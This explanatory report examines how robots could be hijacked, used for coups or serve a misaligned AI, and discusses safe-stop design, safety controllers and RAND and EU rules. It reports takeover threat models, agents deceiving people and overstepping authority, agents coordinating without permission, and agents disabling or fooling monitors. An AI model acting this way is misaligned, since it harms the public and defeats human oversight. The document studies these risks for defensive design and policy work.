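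Attackers without explosives could do more harm with cars than with humanoids. A 40 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 45 joules. A two-tonne car at 100 km/h has about 770,000 joules, or 17,000 times as much.

Hackers can access some cars remotely. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep on an American highway, with a journalist at the wheel, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. They could cut the car's power and, at low speed, disable the brakes, but could then steer it only in reverse. Cars whose software steers at full speed could give an attacker much more control. Hijackers could therefore kill people without AGI or humanoid robots, though AI could help them find security flaws faster and control more machines at once.

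### An AI with its own goals

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies could put a misaligned AI in charge of their robots, so it might not need to break into anything. It adds that a sufficiently capable AI could also take over robots by hacking or by manipulating people, and that the later such an AI arrives, the more robots there will be to take over.

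But the supplement argues that the AI might not need robots. With internet access, it could do anything a remote worker or hacker can do, and it could pay, trick or blackmail people into doing physical work. A couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. The supplement presents this only as a possibility. If it is right, limiting robots would block only one of several ways an AI could cause a catastrophe.

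Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, gives robots a larger role. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, could build a robot economy. At first, its owners would pay millions of people to build factories, and the AI would watch unskilled workers through their phones and coach them through each step. They would also buy car factories, or partner with them, and convert them to make robots. The robots would include humanoids and machines for mining, construction and factory work. AIs in data centres would steer the robots, which would then build more factories and robots.

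Kokotajlo thinks this could happen within months. He expects it to end, by default, in an AI takeover and human extinction, because the AI could pursue its goals better without people. He puts the odds of a better future at roughly 25 to 30%.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that many routes to an AI takeover go through AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster growth in that infrastructure would make a takeover possible sooner. If the number of robots doubled every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, rather than the ten years it would take if it doubled every year.

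Kokotajlo suggests a doubling time of a few weeks or even hours as the upper limit on the speed of growth, because grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours. Grass shows that physics allows such growth, but grass doesn't have to manufacture computer chips. Wartime industry is a closer comparison. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but didn't reach a rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. A superintelligence could plan such a plant much faster, but it would still have to wait for machine tools and parts.

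People could also lose control gradually. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, warn that once machines do most of the work in a sector, people redesign its buildings around the machines and lose the skills to take over again. They say this has already happened in warehouses and ports. The owner of such a site might stop trusting its robots but keep using them because the site couldn't operate without them.

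All of this assumes an AI that tries to gain lasting power, and current models show little sign of doing so. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR said in its *June 2026 progress report* that it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. Overstepping isn't evidence of a plan to take over, but a robot that took a forbidden short cut could still injure someone.

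### Robots and coups

Anyone who wants to seize power by force normally needs soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup failed within three days. Alt and colleagues argue that robots could remove this last check. In a sufficiently automated army, a coup would need the agreement of only a few people at the top instead of thousands.

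A smaller group can also keep a secret more easily. Suppose each participant has a 0.5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. With ten participants, it is about 95%.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a fuller case in 2025, describing three dangers, none of which depends entirely on robots. Leaders could replace staff who might refuse an order with AIs that are loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into an AI that others, including the armed forces, then adopt. And a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

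Making AI more obedient reduces the risk from a misaligned AI but can make a coup easier. Developers could train military robots to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore part of the check that human soldiers provide. But someone has to define which orders are unlawful, and the plotters might control the training.

The plotters would also be taking a risk. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that a coup carried out by AI would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to keep the power for itself, because the leader would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. The reader concedes that if the AI did hand over power as instructed, this would be some evidence that it was obedient.

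People still steer most combat robots, so an order to fire has to pass through many operators, who could refuse it. That protection weakens as each operator supervises more machines. Coup plotters also have to hold the country afterwards. In 1995 James Quinlivan of RAND found that difficult occupations and peacekeeping missions had needed about 20 troops and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, controlling a country of 10 million people would take 200,000 robots if each could do the work of one soldier. Cameras and drones might reduce the number, and plotters who only had to seize a few buildings in the capital would need far fewer.

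Robots could also concentrate power without a coup. Alt and colleagues expect a few very large companies to own most robots, because a fleet requires factories, suppliers and repair services as well as AI. Such companies could gain a lot of influence over a government that depended on their machines.

### Are there enough capable robots?

The numbers and endurance of existing machines differ greatly by type:

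| Machine | Number | Time on one charge |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia | About 2 hours for a Unitree G1 |
| Drones | More than 800,000 registered in the United States in 2025 | Usually 20 to 45 minutes for small models |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | About 2,500 in late 2025 | Several hours |
| Industrial robots | About 4.7 million in use in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics | No limit, as they use mains power |

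An AI that controlled every humanoid robot shipped in 2025 would have about a fifteenth of the 200,000 robots in the example above. There are many more industrial robots, but most are bolted to a factory floor. Many small drones are stored with the battery out most of the time, and a hacker can't reach them while they are off.

These numbers could grow quickly. Vermeer and colleagues cite ABI Research, which expects annual shipments of mobile robots to reach 2.8 million by 2030. If humanoid production doubled every year from its 2025 level, makers would have produced about 100 million by the end of 2037. Kokotajlo's converted car factories could reach that total much sooner. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so making one robot in place of each vehicle would produce 100 million robots in just over a year. But most car plants don't make the compact motors and gearboxes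 that humanoid joints need.

The number of robots also matters less if they can't do the work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee points to their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it, and he thinks current robot hands are far from that. Cotra thinks the main problem is more likely their intelligence. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the same view as Cotra.

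In Ge and colleagues' tests, a person using the same tools as the AI models outperformed them, which offers some support for Cotra's view. But simulated tasks can't show whether a real robot hand is good enough to repair a machine.

*The AI industrial explosion, part 5* notes that language models are also too slow to run the control loop for dexterous work. That slowness protects against an AI that needs robots to assemble electronics, but much less against one that only has to tell a car or drone where to go.

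Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* argues that intelligence and physical work complement each other, so smarter software still needs better machines, whose capability doesn't double every six months. Lee accepts that robots' lower quality might matter less if they were cheap and reliable. For instance, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs so that robots with poor hands could do most tasks.

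### Could robots keep themselves running?

An AI that wanted to survive without people would need robots for every job it depended on. Cotra calls an AI with such robots self-sufficient. If everyone died of a plague, it could keep its power plants running, repair its equipment, mine quartz and make new chips from it. She thinks an AI would need this ability to drive humanity extinct. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that wants to keep existing, but an AI that miscalculated or didn't care about its own future could still kill a great many people.

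Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. His scepticism comes partly from reporting on Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier and needed no major breakthrough, but still aren't everywhere.

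Lee describes a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days. A short battery life matters less for a sudden attack than for holding a city, because an attack might be over in twenty minutes. Most humanoids would stop the same day if people cut the electricity to the charging stations.

Repairing a fleet of robots takes little labour relative to its size. Suppose each of 1,000 robots breaks down once a week and each repair takes four hours. The fleet needs about 570 hours of repair work a day, or about 70 technicians on eight-hour shifts. If robots did the repairs and each worked 12 hours a day, fewer than 50 of the 1,000 would be enough. The fleet would also need robots that can replace a worn elbow motor and someone to keep making the motors, and these conditions are harder to meet.

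Those motors depend on mines, refineries, power lines and chip factories all over the world. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a typical physical job and keep a person for the rest, because specialised machines are cheaper than humanoids. A mine in Chile that still needs a person for 1% of the work needs that person on site. He also thinks textbooks leave out much of what workers know. He suggests that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

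The number of people an AI still needs may be more informative than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Cotra argues that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. Those people might not need special skills if an AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces, though Lee thinks this would still require tens of millions of people. Neither has a detailed count, and Cotra would like someone to map which parts of the AI supply chain still need people and track how the number changes.

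#### Can people simply destroy the robots?

A person can push over a humanoid, block its path or unplug its charger. People can also shut down the data centre, which would stop every robot that needs it for commands. These options work well against a few machines in one place. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a large fleet could mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes, and that a robot able to modify its own body might remove its built-in safety devices. Destroying robots that deliver food or care for patients would also disrupt those services.

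Drones in Ukraine show that easily destroyed machines can still be dangerous. Armies lose them in huge numbers, but factories keep replacing them. An AI that hijacked an existing fleet could not replace its losses without also controlling factories.

### Does physical power stay with people?

Lee's broader objection is that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI control of the world. The AI also needs workers, infrastructure and natural resources, which people control. He made this argument in his newsletter a few years ago and defended it in exchanges with readers on Understanding AI.

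The writer Holden Karnofsky suggested that AIs could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. In response, Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. To build killer robots, it would need a large factory, and local authorities would want to meet the chief executive before issuing a permit. Some workers would realise what they were building and report it. If the AI chose a deserted island instead, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make light weapons, but Lee doubts that they could make the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

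Testing would also take time. In another discussion on Understanding AI, Lee argued that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much faster than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader replied that engineers already build new skyscrapers without first building several prototypes that fail, because they have good models and data. An AI could therefore reduce the number of tests, but novel weapons would probably still need some.

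Lee's argument is strong if an AI has to build an army in secret, but much weaker if people build the army for it. He accepts that putting AI in charge of everything would be dangerous if the AI turned against people, and recommends keeping it away from weapons and other key infrastructure. The Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare suggest that governments may not follow this advice.

An AI could also misuse systems that already direct people. One of Lee's readers imagined an AI inside an Amazon warehouse, where workers pick and pack whatever the computer tells them. It could send drone parts anywhere, then persuade people by phone to assemble them. The same reader suggested that an AI in control of Google Maps could cause traffic jams or keep voters from polling stations. Lee found these examples interesting but couldn't see how they would lead to world domination. He seems right, but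 such disruption could make an attack like the one on the ports much worse.

The remaining disagreement is about persuasion. Lee thinks people trust friends and those they meet face to face, and that an AI starts with neither advantage. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison, though those bosses had loyal followers before they were arrested.

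The supplement's other example is more relevant. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to win their loyalty. Their reaction shows that people can become attached to an AI, but asking a company to restore a product is much easier than committing a crime for an AI.

### Would copies of one model act together?

An AI fleet might run thousands of copies of one model. Kokotajlo expects one to five companies to each have one to three leading models, running in a million copies. He concludes that about ten "minds" would decide almost everything.

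Robots that run copies of the same model share its weaknesses. If the model mistakes a reflection in a glass door for the room ahead, every robot that uses it may do the same at a similar door. But the robots will reach those doors at different times and for different reasons, so the result is a series of accidents rather than a coordinated attack. A shared update could make many robots fail at once, even if they had no common aim.

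To carry out a common plan, the copies would have to keep the same hidden goal despite having different owners, instructions and tasks. They would also have to agree on when to act. They could agree by exchanging messages or, in theory, without communicating, since each copy might work out what the others would decide in its place. Predicting the others' decisions is harder when one copy sees a hospital corridor and another sees an empty warehouse. One of Lee's readers questioned whether an AI would even be aligned with itself.

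AI agents can cooperate in ways that nobody intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the August 2026 finding by METR and the research group Redwood Research that many OpenAI agents had coordinated for days without permission, though the incident involved only software. It also describes an agent that refused to take part because it considered another agent's actions malicious.

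The similarity between copies can also help defenders. If every copy of a model tends to behave badly in a certain situation, testing a few copies in that situation should reveal it. The test fails if the model can tell it is being tested. Alt and colleagues expect robot models to learn to recognise simulations, so they want to test on real robots, which is slower and more expensive.

Copies of a model may not need to agree on a harmful plan to carry it out. A single misaligned orchestrator could give each agent a part that looks harmless, such as driving one truck to a port, with a different entrance for each agent. Running the agents on separate models would help only if those models had enough information about the plan to refuse.

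### What each route would require

The conditions for each route, and how far they hold at the end of 2026, are:

| Route | Condition | Does it hold now? |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | One flaw exposes many robots | Yes, for some makers |
| Hijacking | The robots can kill many people | Yes for cars and armed drones, doubtful for humanoids |
| Hijacking | The attacker can coordinate different kinds of robot | Only in small tests and simulations |
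| Misaligned AI | A general AI controls a large, capable fleet | No public example |
| Misaligned AI | It seeks lasting power and hides its plan | No known case outside artificial scenarios |
| Misaligned AI | It can manage without people, if it is to survive their extinction | No |
| Coup | Robots can replace most of the soldiers and police needed | No |
| Coup | The robots obey a few people, and nobody else can stop them | Not on the necessary scale |

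Hijacking is closest to being possible, because an attack on one city with a single type of vehicle wouldn't need the third condition. For a misaligned AI, the condition about its goals is the hardest to check. METR found that monitoring caught many harmful actions by AI agents, and that reading the written reasoning of the most advanced models would probably work. But it also found that agents could disable or fool some monitoring systems.

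A coup using robots would depend on what the military buys as well as on technology. An army that buys 200,000 robots has to order, store and repair them, so legislators and other officials would have years to decide who may command them. However, a software update could transfer command of those robots from many officers to a few in one night.

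## Should a robot be able to act without its controller?

A robot that needs constant orders becomes useless when its link fails, and it obeys whoever controls the link. If it can act without orders, it keeps working through a link loss, but its owner may be unable to recall it. With a permanent connection, the owner could shut down a fleet without visiting every robot, but Alt and colleagues warn that such a connection creates security and privacy risks.

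The best compromise for most civilian robots seems to be letting them get to safety without their controller but not continue their mission for long. This is harder to build for robots that can't simply stop, such as drones and walking humanoids.

### Three designs

The table compares three ways to design a robot for the loss of its controller:

| Test | Acts only under live command | Finishes or safely abandons its task, then stops | Continues the mission alone |
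|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Stops at once, wherever it is | Reaches a safe place and waits | Keeps working |
| Hijacked or misaligned controller | Obeys until the owner cuts the link | May complete one harmful task after the owner cuts the link | May pursue the whole harmful mission after the owner cuts the link |
| Fault in the robot's own model | The controller can correct it, if it notices in time | Can last until the task ends | Can last until the battery runs out |
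| Harmful order from an authorised user | Obeys for as long as the user keeps giving commands | Carries out one task at most | May carry out the whole mission, or refuse if its own model recognises the harm |

Suppose the four-legged robot in the warehouse loses its link behind a steel rack. If it acts only under live command, it stops in the aisle, where it may block someone's way out. If it can abandon its task safely, it walks back to where it last had a connection and reports what it saw. If it continues alone, it may find a person in the next room, but it can't report this until it is back in range. It also won't receive the order if the fire crew evacuates the building because the roof is about to collapse.

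Letting a robot continue without its controller makes most sense where nobody can give it timely orders and few people are nearby. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself. In a hospital corridor, a robot that continues with a mistaken plan could injure a patient, whereas stopping to wait for help usually delays someone by a few minutes.

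Live command gives limited protection against faults, because a slow general model can detect a problem too late or not at all. A hijacker could also delete the rule that makes the robot stop, unless that rule runs on a part of the robot that its ordinary controller cannot rewrite.

A robot that can judge orders might refuse an order to hurt someone, but it might also refuse to stop when its owner has good reason to stop it. Designers can let the robot refuse an order to act, but never an order to go to a safe state. They still have to decide what counts as a safe state, because a robot carrying a patient down a staircase should not freeze halfway.

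### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis work mostly alone but depend on people for some decisions. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the replies.

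Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63 cases. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates how often cars got stuck at dark lights. But the company did not say how long the stops lasted, and a half-hour stop is much more serious than a two-minute one.

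The effect on emergency services is also uncertain. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. At a hearing three weeks before the filing, its representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The count of two would leave out a stalled taxi that a fire engine had to drive around, even though the taxi obstructed it.

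Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warned of what happens when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. Waymo, however, said that the requests did arrive, but there were too many for the staff to answer promptly.

A fleet staffed on the assumption that cars need help at different times can run smoothly for months and still have far too few people when such an event affects every car at once. Suppose each of 800 cars normally asks for help once every eight hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 100 requests an hour, which one person could barely handle. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, there are 4,800 requests an hour, which would keep 40 people busy. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism matches Waymo's description.

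Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. This is only partly convincing. Waymo could have suspended the service sooner, but the backlog blocked streets because the cars' software made them wait in the road for an answer. Some robotaxis also blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that remote workers may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

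Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, said the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

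Waymo's remedy would probably work better in an earthquake, since backup staff can't help if the mobile network is down. But it leaves more decisions to the car. It also gives attackers a new target, because someone who could falsely mark an area as blacked out might make every Waymo there cross intersections with fewer checks.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A safe state is a condition in which a robot can wait without endangering anyone. It depends on the robot's body:

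| Body | If the motors lose power | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Comes to rest, if it has brakes or level ground | Stop away from doors and traffic |
| Robot arm | Brakes may hold it in place, even if it is pressing on someone | Release the pressure, put down the load, then stop |
| Four-legged robot | Collapses from a low height | Lie down, then switch off the motors |
| Walking humanoid | Falls over | Finish the step, sit or kneel, then switch off the motors |
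| Drone with rotors | Drops to the ground | Fly to a clear place and land |

A wheeled robot stays upright without power because its weight rests on a wide base. A walking humanoid is often partway through a fall that its next step will catch, so it can topple even if the motors lock every joint. Cutting the power also makes the joints give way.

A humanoid robot can be more dangerous when it falls than when it walks. At a walking pace, a 40 kg humanoid has 45 joules of kinetic energy. If it collapses and its centre of mass drops by 60 cm, gravity adds about 235 joules (mass × g × height), five times as much. An emergency button that only cuts the power could therefore make the robot more likely to hurt a person standing next to it.

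Machine builders distinguish between cutting the power immediately, stopping under control before cutting it, and stopping with the power still on. A humanoid usually needs a controlled stop before the power goes off. Standing still with the motors on works only temporarily because it drains the battery and relies on the balancing software, which may be what failed.

A drone that loses all power 50 metres up hits the ground after about three seconds at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering prevents the fall only until the battery is empty. If the nearest clear landing place is 2 km away and the drone flies at 10 metres per second, it needs at least 200 seconds of battery to get there. It has to head there while it still has that much left, even if its link is working.

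Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot's first priority should be to avoid people, its second to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third to move to an area where it can shut down and wait for repair. If a drone has nowhere to land, it should crash where it will not kill anyone or destroy anything vital. These priorities are sensible for drones. But Vermeer and colleagues also suggest that a robot that wanders into a crowded pedestrian area could stop and wait for a clear path. Even if stopping is safe for the people nearby, the robot can still block an ambulance, as the Waymo case shows.

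No list of safe states covers every situation. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot in a kitchen with a child, where there are too many possible scenes to specify in advance. If the robot is holding a pan of boiling water, it should neither stand still within the child's reach nor let go.

### A safety controller on the robot

The compromise design needs something on the robot that can stop or limit it even when the main controller is wrong. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general approach, often called the simplex architecture. A complicated controller runs the robot, with a simple one that engineers can test thoroughly as a backup. A monitor tracks the robot's state and switches to the simple controller before the robot reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover.

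For a wheeled robot, that rule can be a single inequality. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the robot's speed, t the time it needs to react and a its braking deceleration. The robot can still stop in time if

d ≥ vt + v²/2a

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 71 cm to stop. At half that speed it needs 22 cm. If the general model orders full speed towards a door 50 cm away, the safety controller can limit the speed to 1.2 metres per second and lower the limit as the door gets closer, without needing the reason for the order.

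The check must be quick because it runs inside the robot's fast control loop. Alt and colleagues say monitoring methods for physical AI must become much more efficient to work there, so asking a large cloud model to approve every movement would be too slow. A small program on a separate computer, with its own distance sensor and direct control of the brakes, is fast enough and harder for a hijacker to reach.

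#### Limits on speed and force

Fixed limits reduce the harm from any bad order, whether it comes from a hijacker, a misaligned AI or a careless owner. Vermeer and colleagues suggest slow speeds for gardening and housekeeping robots, and a limited grip and range of motion for robots that lift elderly people. Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

A limit can also prevent useful work. The wheeled robot in the warehouse may have to push the jammed door harder than it should ever push a person. Permanently raising the limit to allow for this rare emergency would make the robot more dangerous in everyday use.

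#### Permissions that expire

A temporary permission solves this problem. The fire officer could allow the higher force for 30 seconds, after which the robot returns to its normal limit without a further command. The same method can apply to the whole mission. The robot could be allowed to work for ten minutes, after which it must go to a safe state unless someone renews the permission.

A ten-minute permission lets the robot keep working through most short link losses, but it also lets a hijacked robot continue for up to ten minutes after the owner refuses to renew it. A humanoid could walk 900 metres in that time. Short permissions therefore suit dangerous actions, and longer ones suit slow, harmless work such as mapping an empty building.

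If the AI that commands the robots also renews their permissions, a hijacker who controls the AI can keep those permissions from ever expiring. A separate system therefore has to renew them, and the robot needs a clock that nobody can set back over the network. Even then, someone with a jammer can block the renewals and halt the fleet. That would be an expensive nuisance in a warehouse, but it could be fatal if the robots were holding up a damaged wall.

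#### What a simple controller cannot detect

A safety controller that measures distance and force cannot detect the purpose of a movement. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The movement could be slow, gentle and free of collisions, so it would pass every check described here. Recognising the danger requires a model that can interpret the scene, but such a model is slower and harder to test, and it may be wrong.

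Each on-board safety controller also checks only its own robot. In a coordinated attack on a port, the controller in each truck would detect only a clear road and a legal speed. On-board safety controllers therefore defend well against accidents and crude hijacking, but poorly against a planned attack with many machines.

### RAND's proposed rules

Vermeer and colleagues offer a list of possible rules for mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones. They present them as examples that would need careful study before anyone adopted them. These five bear most directly on independence:

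| Proposed rule | Intended benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in robot controllers | A general AI can't use the robot's body freely | Someone has to decide which models count as AGI |
| Wireless reception only from authorised sources | Fewer ways for a hijacker to get in | A thief can steal an authorised source's credentials |
| Software updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations | Nobody can alter a robot's software while it works | Urgent fixes have to wait until the robot is plugged in |
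| An encrypted channel for human override | People can steer a robot away from danger | A hijacker who gets in can steer it too |
| Remote safe shutdown | People can stop a robot that malfunctions | A hijacker can stop many robots at once |

#### General AI and wireless commands

Under the AGI rule, robots would use narrow AI, specialised for navigation and their particular tasks. An AGI would be allowed to help create that narrow AI, but not to build or download a robot controller without direct human authorisation and supervision. A model slightly short of AGI would still be legal, though it might be quite capable of misusing a robot.

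The wireless rule is stricter in practice. Its safety exception allows an encrypted channel for an authorised human controller or an "overwatch authority", a body that could take control of dangerous robots. Read literally, the rule would forbid an AI in a data centre from commanding mobile robots by radio, whether or not the AI was an AGI. That would outlaw Isola's proposal for most mobile machines and Humanoid's option of running its VLA in the cloud. Waymo's remote workers could probably continue, because they are human.

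The rule would give strong protection against a remote AI takeover. But a robot that depended entirely on its own narrow AI would be closer to the design that keeps operating without its controller, so the override and shutdown channels would matter more.

#### Every override is also a way in

RAND's list would ban most wireless reception but still require receivers for the override, the shutdown channel and radio beacons marking sites that robots must avoid, such as oil refineries. Attackers could target any of these receivers. The beacons pose a particular problem because every maker's robots would have to recognise them. If the signal needs no proof of origin, anyone could build a beacon and use it to keep delivery robots out of a neighbourhood. Signing the signals would prevent this, but someone could still misuse a stolen beacon.

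Designers can limit the damage from a hijacked emergency channel by separating the power to stop a robot from the power to steer it. If the channel can only send a robot to its safe state, a hijacker could halt a fleet but not drive it into a crowd. RAND's override also lets a person direct the robot, much as an air traffic controller directs a pilot. That is useful when a robot stops in a bad place, but it gives a hijacker much more control. A reasonable compromise is to let a remote official stop any robot but let only someone nearby with a physical key move it.

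Stopping robots can also cause harm. Someone who stopped every driverless car in a city at once would cause a worse traffic jam than the San Francisco power cut did. The shutdown channel therefore needs its own limits, such as requiring two people to approve an order to stop more than a few machines.

#### Updates by wire

The wired-update rule would stop attacks that alter a robot's software over the air. Vermeer and colleagues also expect it to ensure regular updates, since robots have to charge. A humanoid that runs for two hours on a charge would get an urgent fix within hours if the charging station had received it. But a malicious update from the maker's own server would still reach every robot through the charging stations.

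The rule would be harder on a fleet during an emergency. Waymo's cars need to learn quickly that an area has lost power. If the law treated that information as a software update, the cars would have to drive through the affected streets to a depot to get it. The rule would have to distinguish changes to a program from information the program uses, and an attacker can exploit both.

#### The economic cost

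Vermeer and colleagues do not quantify the trade-offs of their rules. They say there are few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of robot abilities in every context without a significant trade-off, because the abilities that make a robot valuable also make losing control of it dangerous.

Without cloud control, robots could not share a few data-centre chips, so each would need its own powerful computer. If running the model on board cut a robot's operating time by 45%, the top of the estimated range, the robot would need about 1.8 times as many charges for the same work. Vermeer and colleagues also want each robot to have only the sensors, strength and computing power that its job requires. A household might then need one robot for laundry and another for dishes instead of one general robot.

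They would therefore vary the rules by place and by robot. A robot vacuum would need little regulation in an ordinary home but would be banned from military command centres. Weapons on general, AGI-enabled robots would be illegal in all civilian settings. This seems better than a uniform ban, though it does little about robots that can walk or drive from a permitted place to a forbidden one.

### What the law requires of civilian robots

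No jurisdiction has adopted all of RAND's list. The European Union regulates robot design, and the main new American measure concerns where manufacturers build robots.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | The United States stops authorising most new foreign-made mobile robots |
| 11 September 2026 | EU Cyber Resilience Act: makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| 20 January 2027 | EU Machinery Regulation applies |
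| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act: duties begin for listed high-risk uses |
| 11 December 2027 | EU Cyber Resilience Act: main security requirements apply |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act: duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the matching rules for machinery are due |

#### European rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, notes that a correction moved its starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027. The regulation requires that a failed wireless connection not create a hazard, but leaves the maker to find a safe state that suits the machine. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must also let a supervisor stop it remotely or move it to a safe position, and it must not operate while that supervisory function is off. A robot designed to continue its mission indefinitely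 without a link would have difficulty meeting this rule.

The AI Act would have added its own requirements for robots whose AI performs a safety function, but in 2026 the EU changed this for machinery. EUROGIP, a French organisation working on occupational safety in Europe, explains that makers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which should apply by 2 August 2028. The EU blamed the wider delay to its high-risk rules on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

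For about a year and a half, new robots will have to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the additional AI requirements. Those requirements may be hard to meet. Alt and colleagues say that there are no good technical solutions yet for the monitoring, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity that the AI Act requires of advanced robots.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network, though not cars or certified aircraft, which have their own rules. Makers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw. From December 2027 they must also fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. This would address the slow fixes common among robot makers. The act favours automatic security updates where they suit the product, and a robot that updates itself whenever it charges could combine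 these with RAND's wired updates.

#### Standards for humanoids

Laws like these leave the technical detail to standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) updated its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. That year it was also in the early stages of developing ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including humanoids.

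According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until the EU has harmonised standards for the new rules, makers have to assess risks against current technical standards and, to avoid liability, consider the state of science and technology. Most existing standards suit humanoids poorly because they were written for machines that stay upright without power. Alt and colleagues add that current standards aim to prevent collisions with dangerous force, so most robots that have to touch things for their work need a safety fence or similar equipment; a household humanoid would be useless behind a fence.

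#### American restrictions on foreign robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes a government finding that hostile actors could spy on Americans through such robots or "remotely commandeer the robots". Foreign-made drones had been on the list since December 2025.

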